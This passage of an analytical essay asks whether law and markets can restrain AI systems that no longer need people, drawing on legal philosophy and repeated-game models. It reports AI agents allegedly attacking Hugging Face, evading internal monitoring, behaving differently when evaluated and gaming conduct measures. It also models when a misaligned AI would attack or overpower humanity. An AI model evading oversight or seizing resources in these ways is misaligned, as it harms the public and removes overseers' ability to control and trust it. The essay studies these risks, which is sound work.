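# Whether law and markets can still restrain AI once it no longer needs people

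## What does it mean for law and markets to discipline an AI?

Institutional discipline restrains an agent through the penalties and rewards of law and markets, whatever the agent values. The threat of prison can deter a burglar, and the risk of losing customers can deter a shop from cheating them, even if neither has a conscience. Societies govern companies largely this way, and some lawyers and economists want to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little supervision by using software, spending money or dealing with other parties. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that sharing a law with such machines matters more than sharing values with them.

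Others doubt that the method would survive the machines' growth. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Law and markets restrain an agent by threatening it with losses and offering it gains.
2. Other parties have to deliver those losses and gains. They can do so only if the agent needs something they could withhold, or if it cannot overpower them at low cost.
3. At present people are those other parties. They do the policing, judging, buying and lending, or they control the machines that do.
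4. AI systems may come to need nothing that people supply, and to be able to overpower people at low cost.
5. Conclusion: the law and markets that people run would then stop restraining those systems. Any remaining restraint would have to come from the systems' own values or from other AIs.

Premise 4 needs both of its conditions. An AI that could crush people but still needed their work would have a reason to keep the peace, and so would an AI that needed nothing from people but might lose a fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept the conclusion for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack with trivial losses and would gain almost nothing from trade. They also think that an AI could become very powerful and still fall short of that point. To ignore the harm a conflict would do to its interests, it would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources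 intact and gave people no time to destroy those resources out of spite. They dispute how soon premise 4 will come true more than they dispute the logic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case more starkly in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and lets them make all the big decisions, which the human residents must obey. They predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, regardless of the law. That seems right about mice, which can't bargain or do much that a city needs. The example therefore assumes premise 4 and does not support it, though it does show that legal title is worth very little with nothing to back it up.

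### Dependence, leverage and parity

Suppose a haulage firm has one skilled mechanic. Its lorries bring in $10,000 a week, but would bring in only $4,000 if she left, because nobody else can keep the old engines running. The firm's *dependence* on her is the share of its output it would lose without her, here 60%. *Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it, and she has it because she can quit. Each side's *outside option* is what it would get if the cooperation ended (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). The firm's is $4,000 a week, and hers is perhaps $1,000 at a garage across town. Any weekly wage between $1,000 and $6,000 leaves both better off than if she quit.

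Now the firm buys new lorries that the drivers can mostly repair themselves, so losing the mechanic would cost it only $500 a week. It will not pay her more than that, and she will not stay for less than $1,000, so they part. She has done nothing wrong and is as skilled as before, but the firm now has a better outside option.

The mechanic can still sue if the firm withholds her last month's wages, and the firm cannot fight off the officers who come to collect. *Rough parity* is a balance of power in which neither side can easily overpower the other. A lone mechanic may not have it against a large firm, but she does with the courts and police behind her. Premise 4 describes a party that could fight off the police too. Its outside option would then include what it could take from the other side by force, as well as what it could earn alone.

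### A legal sanction from start to finish

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His complaint alleges that in July about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Somebody first had to find out. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and published a report in August. Officials then pressed for more. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on the last day of that month. Fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General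 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. According to Bonta, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing; it had made 27 public. (These are the company's own reports of lost control. They are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.)

Detection depended on engineers who noticed the problem, managers who answered questions and officials with the authority to ask them. AI agents can already interfere with detection. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

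Next, a court in San Francisco has to judge whether OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court had ruled on either point when the state filed. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

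If the state wins, the judge's order has no effect until people act on it. OpenAI's managers would have to comply, or else court officers would have to go after its accounts and its bank would have to hand over the money. Salib and Goldstein explain that lawyers, judges, police and even soldiers ordinarily enforce the law by default, because law coordinates what millions of people expect of each other and anyone who deviates risks a penalty. They add that whether law can sustain an arrangement depends partly on the underlying balance of interests.

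Last, the offender needs something to lose. California is seeking court orders to end the practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two named defendants would come to $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A different count could produce a much larger total, but the orders and the loss of profits are probably a greater threat to the company than the penalties.

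The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not the agents, so the sanction reaches the agents only through a company that can retrain them or switch them off. Arbel and colleagues, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), expect this indirect route to fail more often as agents run for longer with less supervision. They argue that law will then have to act on the AI itself, by confiscating its assets or denying it a licence, and that a competent agent will refrain from harm if the sanction would, on balance, set back its goal. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, is more doubtful in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), because AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, and the effect of a fine or a prison term on them is therefore unclear. A developer could build in such desires, but they would give the agent conflicts of interest with its user and a reason to resist shutdown.

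These positions are closer than they look. An agent that doesn't value money for its own sake still has reason to avoid losing it if it needs money to achieve its goal. But punishment can deter the agent only if it would be better off behaving. Salib and Goldstein point out in a Lawfare summary of their work that an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to fear from punishment.

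Under Premise 4, the difficulty is instead that nobody can inflict the loss, even though the AI may mind it a great deal. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists the available sanctions (disabling an agent, deregistering it, barring it from certain activities, taking its assets, modifying it, or destroying it) and warns that people may become unable to disable or destroy agents more capable than they are. Developers can still halt their agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026.

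### A market sanction from start to finish

Suppose a company rents out AI agents, and one of them copies clients' private files. An employee tells a newspaper. Some customers cancel, and a few good engineers leave for a competitor. The firm that supplies the company's computing power, worried about its own reputation, declines to renew the contract. Lenders see revenue falling and ask for higher interest, then stop lending. All of this happens without a court ruling or the use of force, because each party can simply stop dealing with the company.

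This also takes people at every step. Somebody has to learn of the misconduct and care about it. Customers must have money and another seller to spend it with. A supplier must control something the company cannot easily get elsewhere, because its refusal fails if even one other supplier is willing to step in. People currently have most of this power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at about 70% of American output and labour's share at about 60%. The paper also describes how AI could weaken the sanction long before it stopped needing people altogether. An industry that decent workers shun could staff itself with AI, a strike would cost an employer less, and consumers who had lost their wages would have less spending to withdraw.

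If an AI traded on its own account, market discipline would depend on its reputation. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) starts from a standard result in game theory that records of past conduct can sustain cooperation, because future partners see bad behaviour and punish it. But agents might erase or falsify their records. The paper cites a model by Pei in which such tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, though cooperation can sometimes survive among players with intermediate lifespans. Software that can run indefinitely seems closer to the long-lived players.

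Market discipline depends entirely on the offender needing something from the people who boycott it, because otherwise the boycott has no effect. The law can restrain an offender who needs nothing from its victim, as long as the enforcers can overpower it. The two could therefore fail at different times, since an AI might stop needing human customers years before it could defy a court order, or might be able to defy the court while it still needed customers.

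### Restraint from outside and an agent's own values

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to view it as a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences for himself. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, the internal point of view, in which people use rules as standards for judging their own conduct and that of others. Such people follow the rules even when nobody is watching. Kolt applies this contrast to AI, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, raises the possibility of designing systems that accept law in Hart's sense rather than simply avoid penalties.

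The argument that law and markets would lose their power to discipline AI applies only to an AI like Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid sanctions. An AI that took the internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for its own conduct, would keep obeying after every sanction had lapsed. An AI with strong *alignment*, the degree to which a system itself gives weight to what is good for people, would also keep obeying in most cases. These traits are different, since an AI could honour every contract without caring about the people who signed it.

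While sanctions still work, an AI that obeys the law on principle is hard to distinguish from one that obeys to avoid punishment. Tests help less than one would hope. Kolt notes that AI agents often detect when they are being evaluated and act differently, and that they tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measure of good conduct without behaving well. Lawful behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would behave once nobody could punish it.

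### Three separate claims

People who worry about AI's independence often conflate three claims: that discipline weakens, that the AI then breaks the rules, and that people end up worse off. Evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The numbered argument sets out to establish only that discipline weakens, which is a claim about incentives. Rule-breaking also takes a motive. Many people who find a wallet in an empty street return it, even though they could keep it without being punished. Salib and Goldstein's account of dangerous AI includes a motive because it assumes the AI's goals conflict with human ones. Without such an assumption, and without a reason to think other AIs would not enforce the rules, we can only guess that an AI able to break the law safely would do so.

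Whether people are harmed is a separate question, and the answer depends on the baseline used for comparison. The *pre-AI baseline* is how well off people were before advanced AI. It can be better than their later outside option, because the changed economy might offer them very little if cooperation ended. Suppose the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 and AIs unlawfully take 800. People have suffered an enormous theft, but the 200 units they have left are twice what they had before.

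The reverse can happen too. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Every sale in that economy could be lawful. In a milder version, people keep their living standards but lose their say over what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an enormous loss in itself, though someone who measures welfare by consumption alone would not.

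The people who control an AI could also escape discipline. Governments have always needed officials, soldiers and taxpayers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could free a state from needing any of them. Kolt sees a similar danger in AI that enforces the law, since the companies or rulers who control it could decide which laws to apply and against whom. In these cases the AI may be perfectly obedient, and its obedience makes soldiers and officials dispensable. Making it respect its owners' wishes more would not help anyone else. Sanctions on the owners might help while they still need banks, customers and staff, or cannot defy a court.

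## Why would rules bind only parties of roughly equal power?

The idea that rules hold only between rough equals goes back at least to the fifth century BC, and writers have used it to make two different claims. The *explanatory thesis* is that if one side is far stronger and has nothing to fear from the other, rules that protect the weaker side will not hold in practice. The *moral thesis* is that the stronger side then commits no injustice, because it owes the weaker side nothing as a matter of justice. It is easy to accept the first thesis without the second, just as someone can expect an unlocked bicycle to be stolen without thinking that the thief has a right to it.

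### The prediction that rules will fail

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island outside its empire, and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914), the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss whether the demand is fair, since "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". In another English version, *Thucydides' Melian Dialogue*, they say the standard of justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". They do not claim to be acting justly, but say that anyone with their power would do the same. Thucydides wrote these speeches for them, and he does not say that he agrees.

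The Melians argued that restraint was in Athens' own interest. Athens might fall one day, and would then want others to honour appeals to fairness. Attacking a neutral would also turn every other neutral into an enemy. The Athenian envoys replied that they worried more about their own subjects, who would take mercy for weakness. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

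Twelve years later Athens surrendered to Sparta. The historian Xenophon reports that the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians, and that Corinth and Thebes wanted Sparta to destroy the city. Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the Persian wars. Its real motive may have been to keep Athens as a check on Thebes, so the episode is poor evidence that justice restrained anyone. Still, Sparta did not treat the Athenians as they had treated the Melians, though it had the power to.

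In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in power because the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. This equality at first leads them to fight, since everyone has a similar hope of winning. But nobody can become safe by strength alone, so everybody has a reason to accept a common authority. Hobbes thought this authority must be far stronger than any subject, because agreements with no force behind them give no security. He also thought the sovereign was not subject to its own civil laws. On his account, law therefore needs rough equality among the subjects and a ruler much more powerful than they are.

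Hobbes also wrote that a person with irresistible power would have had no reason to give up the natural right to rule everyone else, and he rested God's right to rule on the same kind of power. So he seems to have held a version of both theses.

Adam Smith thought that nations respect one another's rights only when they are roughly equal in power. In book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that Europeans had such superior force when they reached the Americas and the East Indies that they could commit every sort of injustice there with impunity. He hoped that the world's peoples would eventually become equal in courage and force, because the resulting mutual fear "can alone overawe the injustice of independent nations". He expected trade to help by spreading knowledge and improvements. Smith called the Europeans' conduct unjust even though nobody could have stopped it, so he must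 have thought that the weaker peoples had rights all along.

In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart lists five facts about people that make certain rules necessary for them to survive together: they are vulnerable to attack, approximately equal, limited in altruism, short of resources, and limited in understanding and strength of will. By approximate equality he means that no individual can dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. If some people were immensely stronger than others, or needed less rest, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from mutual restraint.

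In Hart's argument, approximate equality also makes enforcement possible. Most people would follow basic rules willingly, but they would be foolish to do so if cheats could exploit them, so they need sanctions to protect them. Sanctions work only if the law's supporters are stronger than the people who break it. If the lawbreakers were stronger, punishing them would be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. Hart thought that the weak would then have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and live under their "protection". Several strongmen would probably emerge, because resources are scarce, and the risk of losing a war might keep an uneasy peace between them. They might accept rules, but only on matters that none of them cared enough to fight over.

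Hart's evidence was international law, since states differ in strength far more than individuals do. He wrote that for centuries this disparity had made organised sanctions impossible and kept law away from issues that states considered vital. Lesser (2014) similarly writes in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law* that states and tribunals can enforce international law against defeated, weak or unpopular countries, though often haphazardly, but may be unable to enforce it even that way against strong ones.

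Hart still considered international law to be law. Governments argue about it by citing treaties and precedents, as lawyers do, and a newly independent state is bound by its general obligations without having signed anything. Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, goes further and argues that it is also a legal system. Neither conclusion settles whether international law restrains a powerful state that wants to break it. Payandeh cites Goldsmith and Posner, who argue that a state's interests determine whether it complies. Lesser answers that people have said the same about individuals and domestic law. That is a fair reply to doubts about whether international law is law, but it doesn't remove the difference between how international and domestic law are enforced.

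Trade disputes give a rough test, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) can permit a country that wins a case to retaliate with tariffs. In 2003 the European Union threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports after WTO judges ruled against US steel tariffs, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. Antigua and Barbuda also won a case against the United States, over online gambling, and in 2007 received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market. Two disputes can't prove much, and American firms that bought steel had also lobbied against the steel tariffs. But both cases involved the same respondent and legal system, and the winners' leverage differed by a factor of about a hundred.

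### Strength is only part of it

Hobbes and Hart both begin with individuals, but individuals rarely face each other alone. A group can be overwhelmingly strong even though any one of its members could be killed in their sleep. Hart points out that a society's rules must protect some of its members, or nobody would uphold them, but they need not protect everyone. Those they protect can use their combined power to hold down a subject group, which may be smaller or larger than their own. How far they succeed depends on their weapons, solidarity and discipline, and on how well the subject group can organise. Hart's examples are slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa under apartheid.

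A legal order can work well for most of its members and still contain a *carve-out*, which withdraws legal protection from one group while keeping it for everyone else. Hart argues that courts, officials and a central legislature increase this danger, because a simpler society needs wide support to enforce anything, while a state can use its organised power against people whose support it doesn't need.

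In his essay "Lineages of the Rule of Law" (2003), the political theorist Stephen Holmes asks why people who hold power would ever accept legal limits when they, rather than the judges, have the soldiers. Drawing largely on Machiavelli, he answers that rulers want things that are hard to get by force. A king can seize a merchant's gold once, but if he wants her to lend to him next year or bring her ships into his port, he has to make his behaviour predictable, and submitting to courts is one way to do that. Armies also fight better when soldiers expect to keep their pay, and officials report more honestly when they don't expect to be executed for bringing bad news.

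On this view, rulers extend legal protection first to groups whose willing cooperation they need, and to others later or not at all. The law becomes more even-handed as more groups gain something to bargain with and none can dominate the rest. This amends the explanatory thesis, since rules can hold across a large gap in strength if the stronger party depends on the weaker one.

Dependence does not protect the weaker party if the stronger can command what it needs. Slave owners depended heavily on slaves, but slaves mostly could not refuse without suffering more than they could bear. A merchant can refuse a ruler's terms because she can sail to another port. Some work is also harder to command because it is harder to check. An overseer can count sacks of cotton, but a ruler can't easily tell whether a banker has offered his best terms or a scout has reported everything he saw. So how much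 leverage a worker gains from being needed depends on the kind of work and on whether the worker can leave.

### Rules that the strong keep anyway

Rules can hold even when the stronger party neither fears nor needs the weaker one, contrary to a literal reading of the explanatory thesis. Cattle cannot organise or retaliate, yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to them in 1822 because enough people cared. Owners did need their cattle, but as property to use, and that need had not stopped people from beating them.

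Experiments on the "dictator game" test something similar with people. One participant, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say and cannot retaliate. In a 2011 analysis of over a hundred such experiments, the legal scholar Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away about 28% on average, and roughly a third gave nothing. But when John List (2007) also let dictators take money from the stranger, far fewer gave anything. The sums are also small, and the dictators know a researcher will see the results.

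Hart denied that fear is the normal reason for obeying rules. He was arguing against John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist who treated laws as orders backed by threats. As Payandeh puts Hart's objection, people voluntarily accept rules and act on them whatever the prospect of punishment. Hart thought some people take this internal point of view out of long-term self-interest, while others care about their fellows, follow a tradition without much thought, or just want to do as others do. He also argued that coercion cannot begin without such people, because a ruler needs guards, and the guards must for the most part accept some rules among themselves without other guards to force them.

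So a strong party may well keep rules that it could safely break. But taking the internal point of view doesn't determine whom the rules protect. Hart describes slave owners who remained morally very sensitive to each other's claims while seeing their slaves as mere objects for use. Many of them presumably took the internal point of view towards their society's law, including the parts that made people into property. Their respect for the law helped to keep those people enslaved.

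The explanatory thesis is therefore defensible only in a fairly modest form. When a strong party neither fears nor needs a weak one, the rules between them last only as long as the strong party's own values support them. That may be a long time, but the weak party has little control over it, and its main option is persuasion.

### The judgement that nothing is owed

The best-known argument for the moral thesis is by David Hume, in section III of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By "justice" Hume mostly means respect for property and promises. To show that its whole value comes from its usefulness, he imagines circumstances in which it would be useless. If nature supplied everything in unlimited quantities, nobody would bother to claim property. If everyone loved everyone else as much as themselves, promises would be pointless. After a shipwreck, or in a besieged and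 starving city, people may take whatever keeps them alive. Hume concludes that justice applies only when goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately selfish.

Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among people, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could hold no property against us and would have to give up whatever we wanted. The relationship would be one of command and obedience rather than society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads him as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions from which duties of justice arise.

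Hume thus denies the creatures justice without permitting cruelty to them. Someone with a right to her field can demand it back and call on others to help her, but Hume's creatures keep theirs only by permission. A kind master may let them stay for centuries, and if he then changes his mind and takes the field, for Hume that would be unkind but not theft.

A few paragraphs later, Hume imagines people who do not need to cooperate, without changing their relative strength. If each person could survive and reproduce entirely alone, he argues, nobody would have any use for justice or practise it. He therefore thinks that either inequality between the parties or their independence from each other is enough to remove justice.

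Hume says animals are plainly in the same position as his imagined creatures, but his human examples are less clear-cut. Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians", he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The wording suggests that Europeans were mistaken, though Hume does not say whether they overrated their strength or misjudged what it entitled them to do. He also says that men in many nations keep women in a condition like slavery. In his account, men in every country have enough combined force to do this, but women commonly break up the alliance through social skill and charm. This explanation rests on leverage and makes a woman's rights depend on how persuasive she is, which should worry anyone who thinks unpersuasive people have the same rights.

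Hume's argument about the weak creatures has a gap. He says that rules of property would be useless because exercising such power causes no inconvenience, but this is true only for the masters. A rule that let the creatures keep their food would be very useful to them, so rules of property would be useful if we count everyone affected. Hume reaches his conclusion only by leaving out the creatures' interests, and on Baier's reading he leaves them out because the creatures had no power to help shape the convention. But whether power should decide whose interests count is the question in dispute.

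In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier takes morality to be the constraints that rational people, each pursuing their own interests, would agree to. Such people gain from cooperating only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. Otherwise one party may do best by coercing the other, and on Gauthier's theory it has no reason to refrain. He accepts that this morality excludes animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities.

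Gauthier argues that a stable agreement has to start from what each side would have without coercion. He tells a story of masters who free their slaves in return for a promise of continued service. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, so the agreement collapses. Gauthier's requirement helps weaker people only if the strong would gain by cooperating with them once the coercion stopped.

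John Rawls is often listed alongside Hume and Gauthier, but for him rough equality helps explain why questions of justice arise and has no role in deciding who gets more. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he describes the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. People live close together, resources are moderately scarce, their plans conflict, and they are similar enough in their powers that none can dominate the rest. Yet his summary of these conditions mentions only conflicting claims and moderate scarcity. Rawls then asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or social position, so that no one could use superior strength to bargain for better terms. He says that giving to each according to "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

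Allen Buchanan rejects the premise that Gauthier adds. In "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), he argues that basic rights rest on features of the person who holds them, not on what that person can contribute or what damage they can do. He develops a second argument, which does not presuppose this, in "The Morality of Inclusion" (1993). Who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A person with severe dyslexia might contribute as much as anyone in a farming village and far less in an economy of offices. If rights depend on contribution, the move from farms to offices takes away some of her rights, and she cannot complain that the move was unfair to her, because only contributors have claims of justice. That seems backwards, because a theory of justice should be able to assess the choice between economies.

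Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that the tradition of basing justice on bargains for mutual advantage wrongly starts from independent adults of similar ability. Everyone starts life helpless, many end it that way, and some need care throughout. She holds that justice requires securing certain central capabilities for each person, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not that person contributes as much in return. She also criticises Rawls for postponing the claims of people with severe mental disabilities until after he has settled the basic principles.

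A serious reply from Gauthier's side is that a morality built on mutual advantage gives each participant a reason to comply, whereas Nussbaum's approach has to rely on sympathy and, as she accepts, demands a lot of it. This suggests that justice towards the powerless will be hard to sustain, but it doesn't show that they have no claim to it. The moral thesis looks hard to defend without assuming that obligation requires self-interest, which few people would accept in the case of a disabled child. This objection doesn't affect the explanatory thesis, because the strong can ignore a valid claim.

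### Providing for people who can give nothing back

Peter Vanderschraaf keeps Gauthier's self-interested agents but denies that they must abandon those with nothing to offer. "Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable" (2011) presents a repeated game in which each round pairs two people, one of whom can give something up to benefit the other. Most people are providers in some rounds and recipients in others, but the vulnerable are always recipients.

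In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe are farmers who each need help from time to time. Each time one person helps another, the helper loses 2 points and the person helped gains 6. Their neighbour Dov is bedridden, often needs help and can never return it. The farmers follow one rule, which is to help anybody in good standing. A farmer who refuses someone in good standing loses her own, and the others refuse her the next time she needs help. Dov never has the chance to refuse anyone, so he is always in good standing.

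If Ana refuses to help Dov, she keeps 2, but the next time she needs help, Ben and Chloe refuse and she loses 6. She therefore does better by helping Dov, even if she doesn't care about him. Ben and Chloe also have reason to punish her, since whichever of them would have helped her keeps 2. The arrangement survives only if the future matters enough to the farmers. Dov gets help, despite having no leverage over anyone, because the farmers have leverage over each other.

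The game shows that a society built on mutual advantage need not exclude those who contribute nothing, but not that it will include them. Suppose the farmers followed a slightly different rule, under which a person loses her good standing only for refusing a fellow farmer. That rule is just as stable and less of a burden on the farmers. If Dov needs help 12 times a year and the farmers share the work equally, each of them saves 8 a year by dropping him. No farmer can safely switch to the new rule alone, but all three can switch together, and their only self-interested reason not to is the trouble of agreeing to do it.

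Vanderschraaf's result therefore requires the providers to need one another's help, expect to go on needing it, and be able to find out when one of them has refused. They must also already treat refusing Dov as an offence, and self-interest alone does not explain why they would have adopted that rule rather than the less demanding one. They may fear ending up like Dov, which would make the rule a kind of insurance, or they may have inherited the rule or once liked him. A farmer who could never fall ill and had no use for her neighbours' help might still have inherited the rule or once liked Dov, but she would have no fear of ending up like him, and the others could not punish her for leaving him to starve.

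## When does it pay a stronger party to keep to the rules?

Suppose a baron controls a mountain pass. He earns 10 a year, 6 from merchants' tolls and 4 from rent on his land. He could instead rob a caravan and take goods worth 30, but the merchants would then use another road forever, leaving him with only the rent. He doesn't care what happens to the merchants, and no court can reach him.

Economists analyse choices like this as a repeated game, using five quantities:

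- *c* is what the stronger party gets in each period while it cooperates (10 for the baron).
- *w* is what it would get in each period on its own, once cooperation has ended (4).
- *T* is the one-time gain from seizing what the other side has (30).
- *F* is what the seizure would cost it, for example in a fight or a fine (0 so far).
- *β*, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit due next period. It is 0.9 for the baron, because he is impatient or because he thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the arrangement will end anyway.

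An income of c in every period is worth c/(1 − β) today. A party that seizes gets T − F now and w in every later period, which is worth βw/(1 − β) today. So it pays to keep to the rules if

c/(1 − β) ≥ T − F + βw/(1 − β)

For the baron, the left side is 100 and the right side is 30 + 36 = 66, so he leaves the caravans alone. Suppose he builds his own trading business and would earn 10 a year with or without the merchants. The left side is still 100, but the right side is now 30 + 90 = 120, so he robs them. To deter him, the robbery would have to cost him at least 20. The merchants might impose that cost by hiring guards, or a king might do so with a fine of 100 that the baron had a one-in-five chance of having to pay.

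The baron would turn to robbery before he stopped needing the merchants altogether. With F at zero, the rules fail once w passes about 7.8, when the merchants still provide about 22% of his income. If robbery costs him 10, the rules hold until that share falls to about 11%. If it costs him 20, they hold even when the merchants contribute nothing, so the ability to hurt him can make up for his no longer needing them.

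A very patient party, such as an AI that could run for centuries, has a longer future to lose, but this makes it safer only while cooperation adds something to that future. With β at 0.99, the merchants would need to supply only about 2% of the baron's income for him to keep to the rules. But when he can do just as well alone (w equals c), β drops out of the condition, so his patience makes no difference and the rules hold only if T − F is no more than c.

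The value of w also depends on who else reacts. If the baron's bankers and suppliers desert him along with the merchants, he may get much less than 10 a year. The farmers' leverage over one another protected Dov in the same way.

### Trade against attack

Salib and Goldstein use a repeated game to argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They begin with a single confrontation between people and a misaligned AI, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack simply by switching the AI off or retraining it. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

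A law that only forbade people to delete AIs might not solve the problem. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a law shifts 1,500 from people to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and people keep 3,500. But if attacking alone yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AI would want at least 1,000, and people would want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, which together exceed 3,999. A promise that only moves value from one side to the other depends on finely balanced payoffs, and the side that gives up value always has a reason to break it.

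In the model, each side gains 3 from a contract that both honour, and neither gains by breaching it because courts award damages. This is far less than the 5,000 gained from an attack, but trade can continue for many rounds if neither side attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the attack would have brought.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but this holds only for a very patient player. With a discount factor of β, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − β), which exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade needs about 3,600 rounds to be worth more than 5,000. At 0.999, even trading forever is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough.

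This condition is harder to meet when the parties trade less often. If a round lasts a day, a β of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today, which is not especially patient. If a round lasts a year, hardly anyone is that patient. The discount factor also has to account for the risk that trade will stop for some other reason. An AI that saw a 1% chance each day of its developer replacing it would have a daily β of at most 0.99, and trading daily would be worth no more than 300 to it. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would presumably reduce this risk, since an AI could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it.

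Their game also favours trade by not letting an AI that attacks keep its earnings. An AI that earns 3,000 from 1,000 rounds of trade and then attacks ends with 5,000 in total. If it could keep its earnings, it would end with 8,000. In every round it would then choose between 5,000 now and whatever trade was still to come, so past trade would give it no reason to hold back. An AI's restraint therefore depends on expecting enough future trade. Salib and Goldstein do note that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed last round.

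The model also fixes the prize at 5,000 no matter how long the AI goes on working after its victory. Suppose the AI could make 2.9 per round by itself. Trade would then add only 0.1 per round, and even an AI that didn't discount future gains would need about 50,000 rounds of trade to do better than if it had attacked. If it could make 3 by itself, trade would never make up the difference. Salib and Goldstein accept that contract rights would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left, meaning no task they could do while giving up less than an AI would.

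Even when both sides would gain more from trade, they may still attack each other. An AI that expects people to attack can expect a payoff of 1,000 from attacking too and nothing from trying to trade, so each side needs some assurance that the other won't attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early, while people could still choose to dominate them, would help provide that assurance.

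They apply the argument only to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human-level, with a wide margin either way. People can reliably control anything weaker. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity, and if the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They also concede that rights could make things worse by delaying a fight while a moderately powerful AI gathers the resources to become a high-power one.

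### Peace on worse terms

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the cost of fighting with a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would expect to end up with 40% of the original resources on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

Now suppose the AI would win nine times out of ten and the war would destroy only 5% of what is at stake. The AI expects 85.5% from fighting and people expect 9.5%. Both sides still prefer peace, but the AI will accept it only on terms that leave people with at most 14.5%. So a stronger party may keep the peace, and perhaps even the law, while the weaker party's share shrinks. This example doesn't show whether people would end up worse off than they were before AI.

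Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, takes up that question in a single-author preprint. He compares the bargain people would get with the pre-AI baseline. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI wants resources for a goal of its own, and in the simplest case it does not care about people at all. Three numbers then settle whether it would accept any deal that leaves people above the baseline:

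- *θ* (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people's cooperation. At θ = 0.7 it would lose 30%, so its dependence is 1 − θ.
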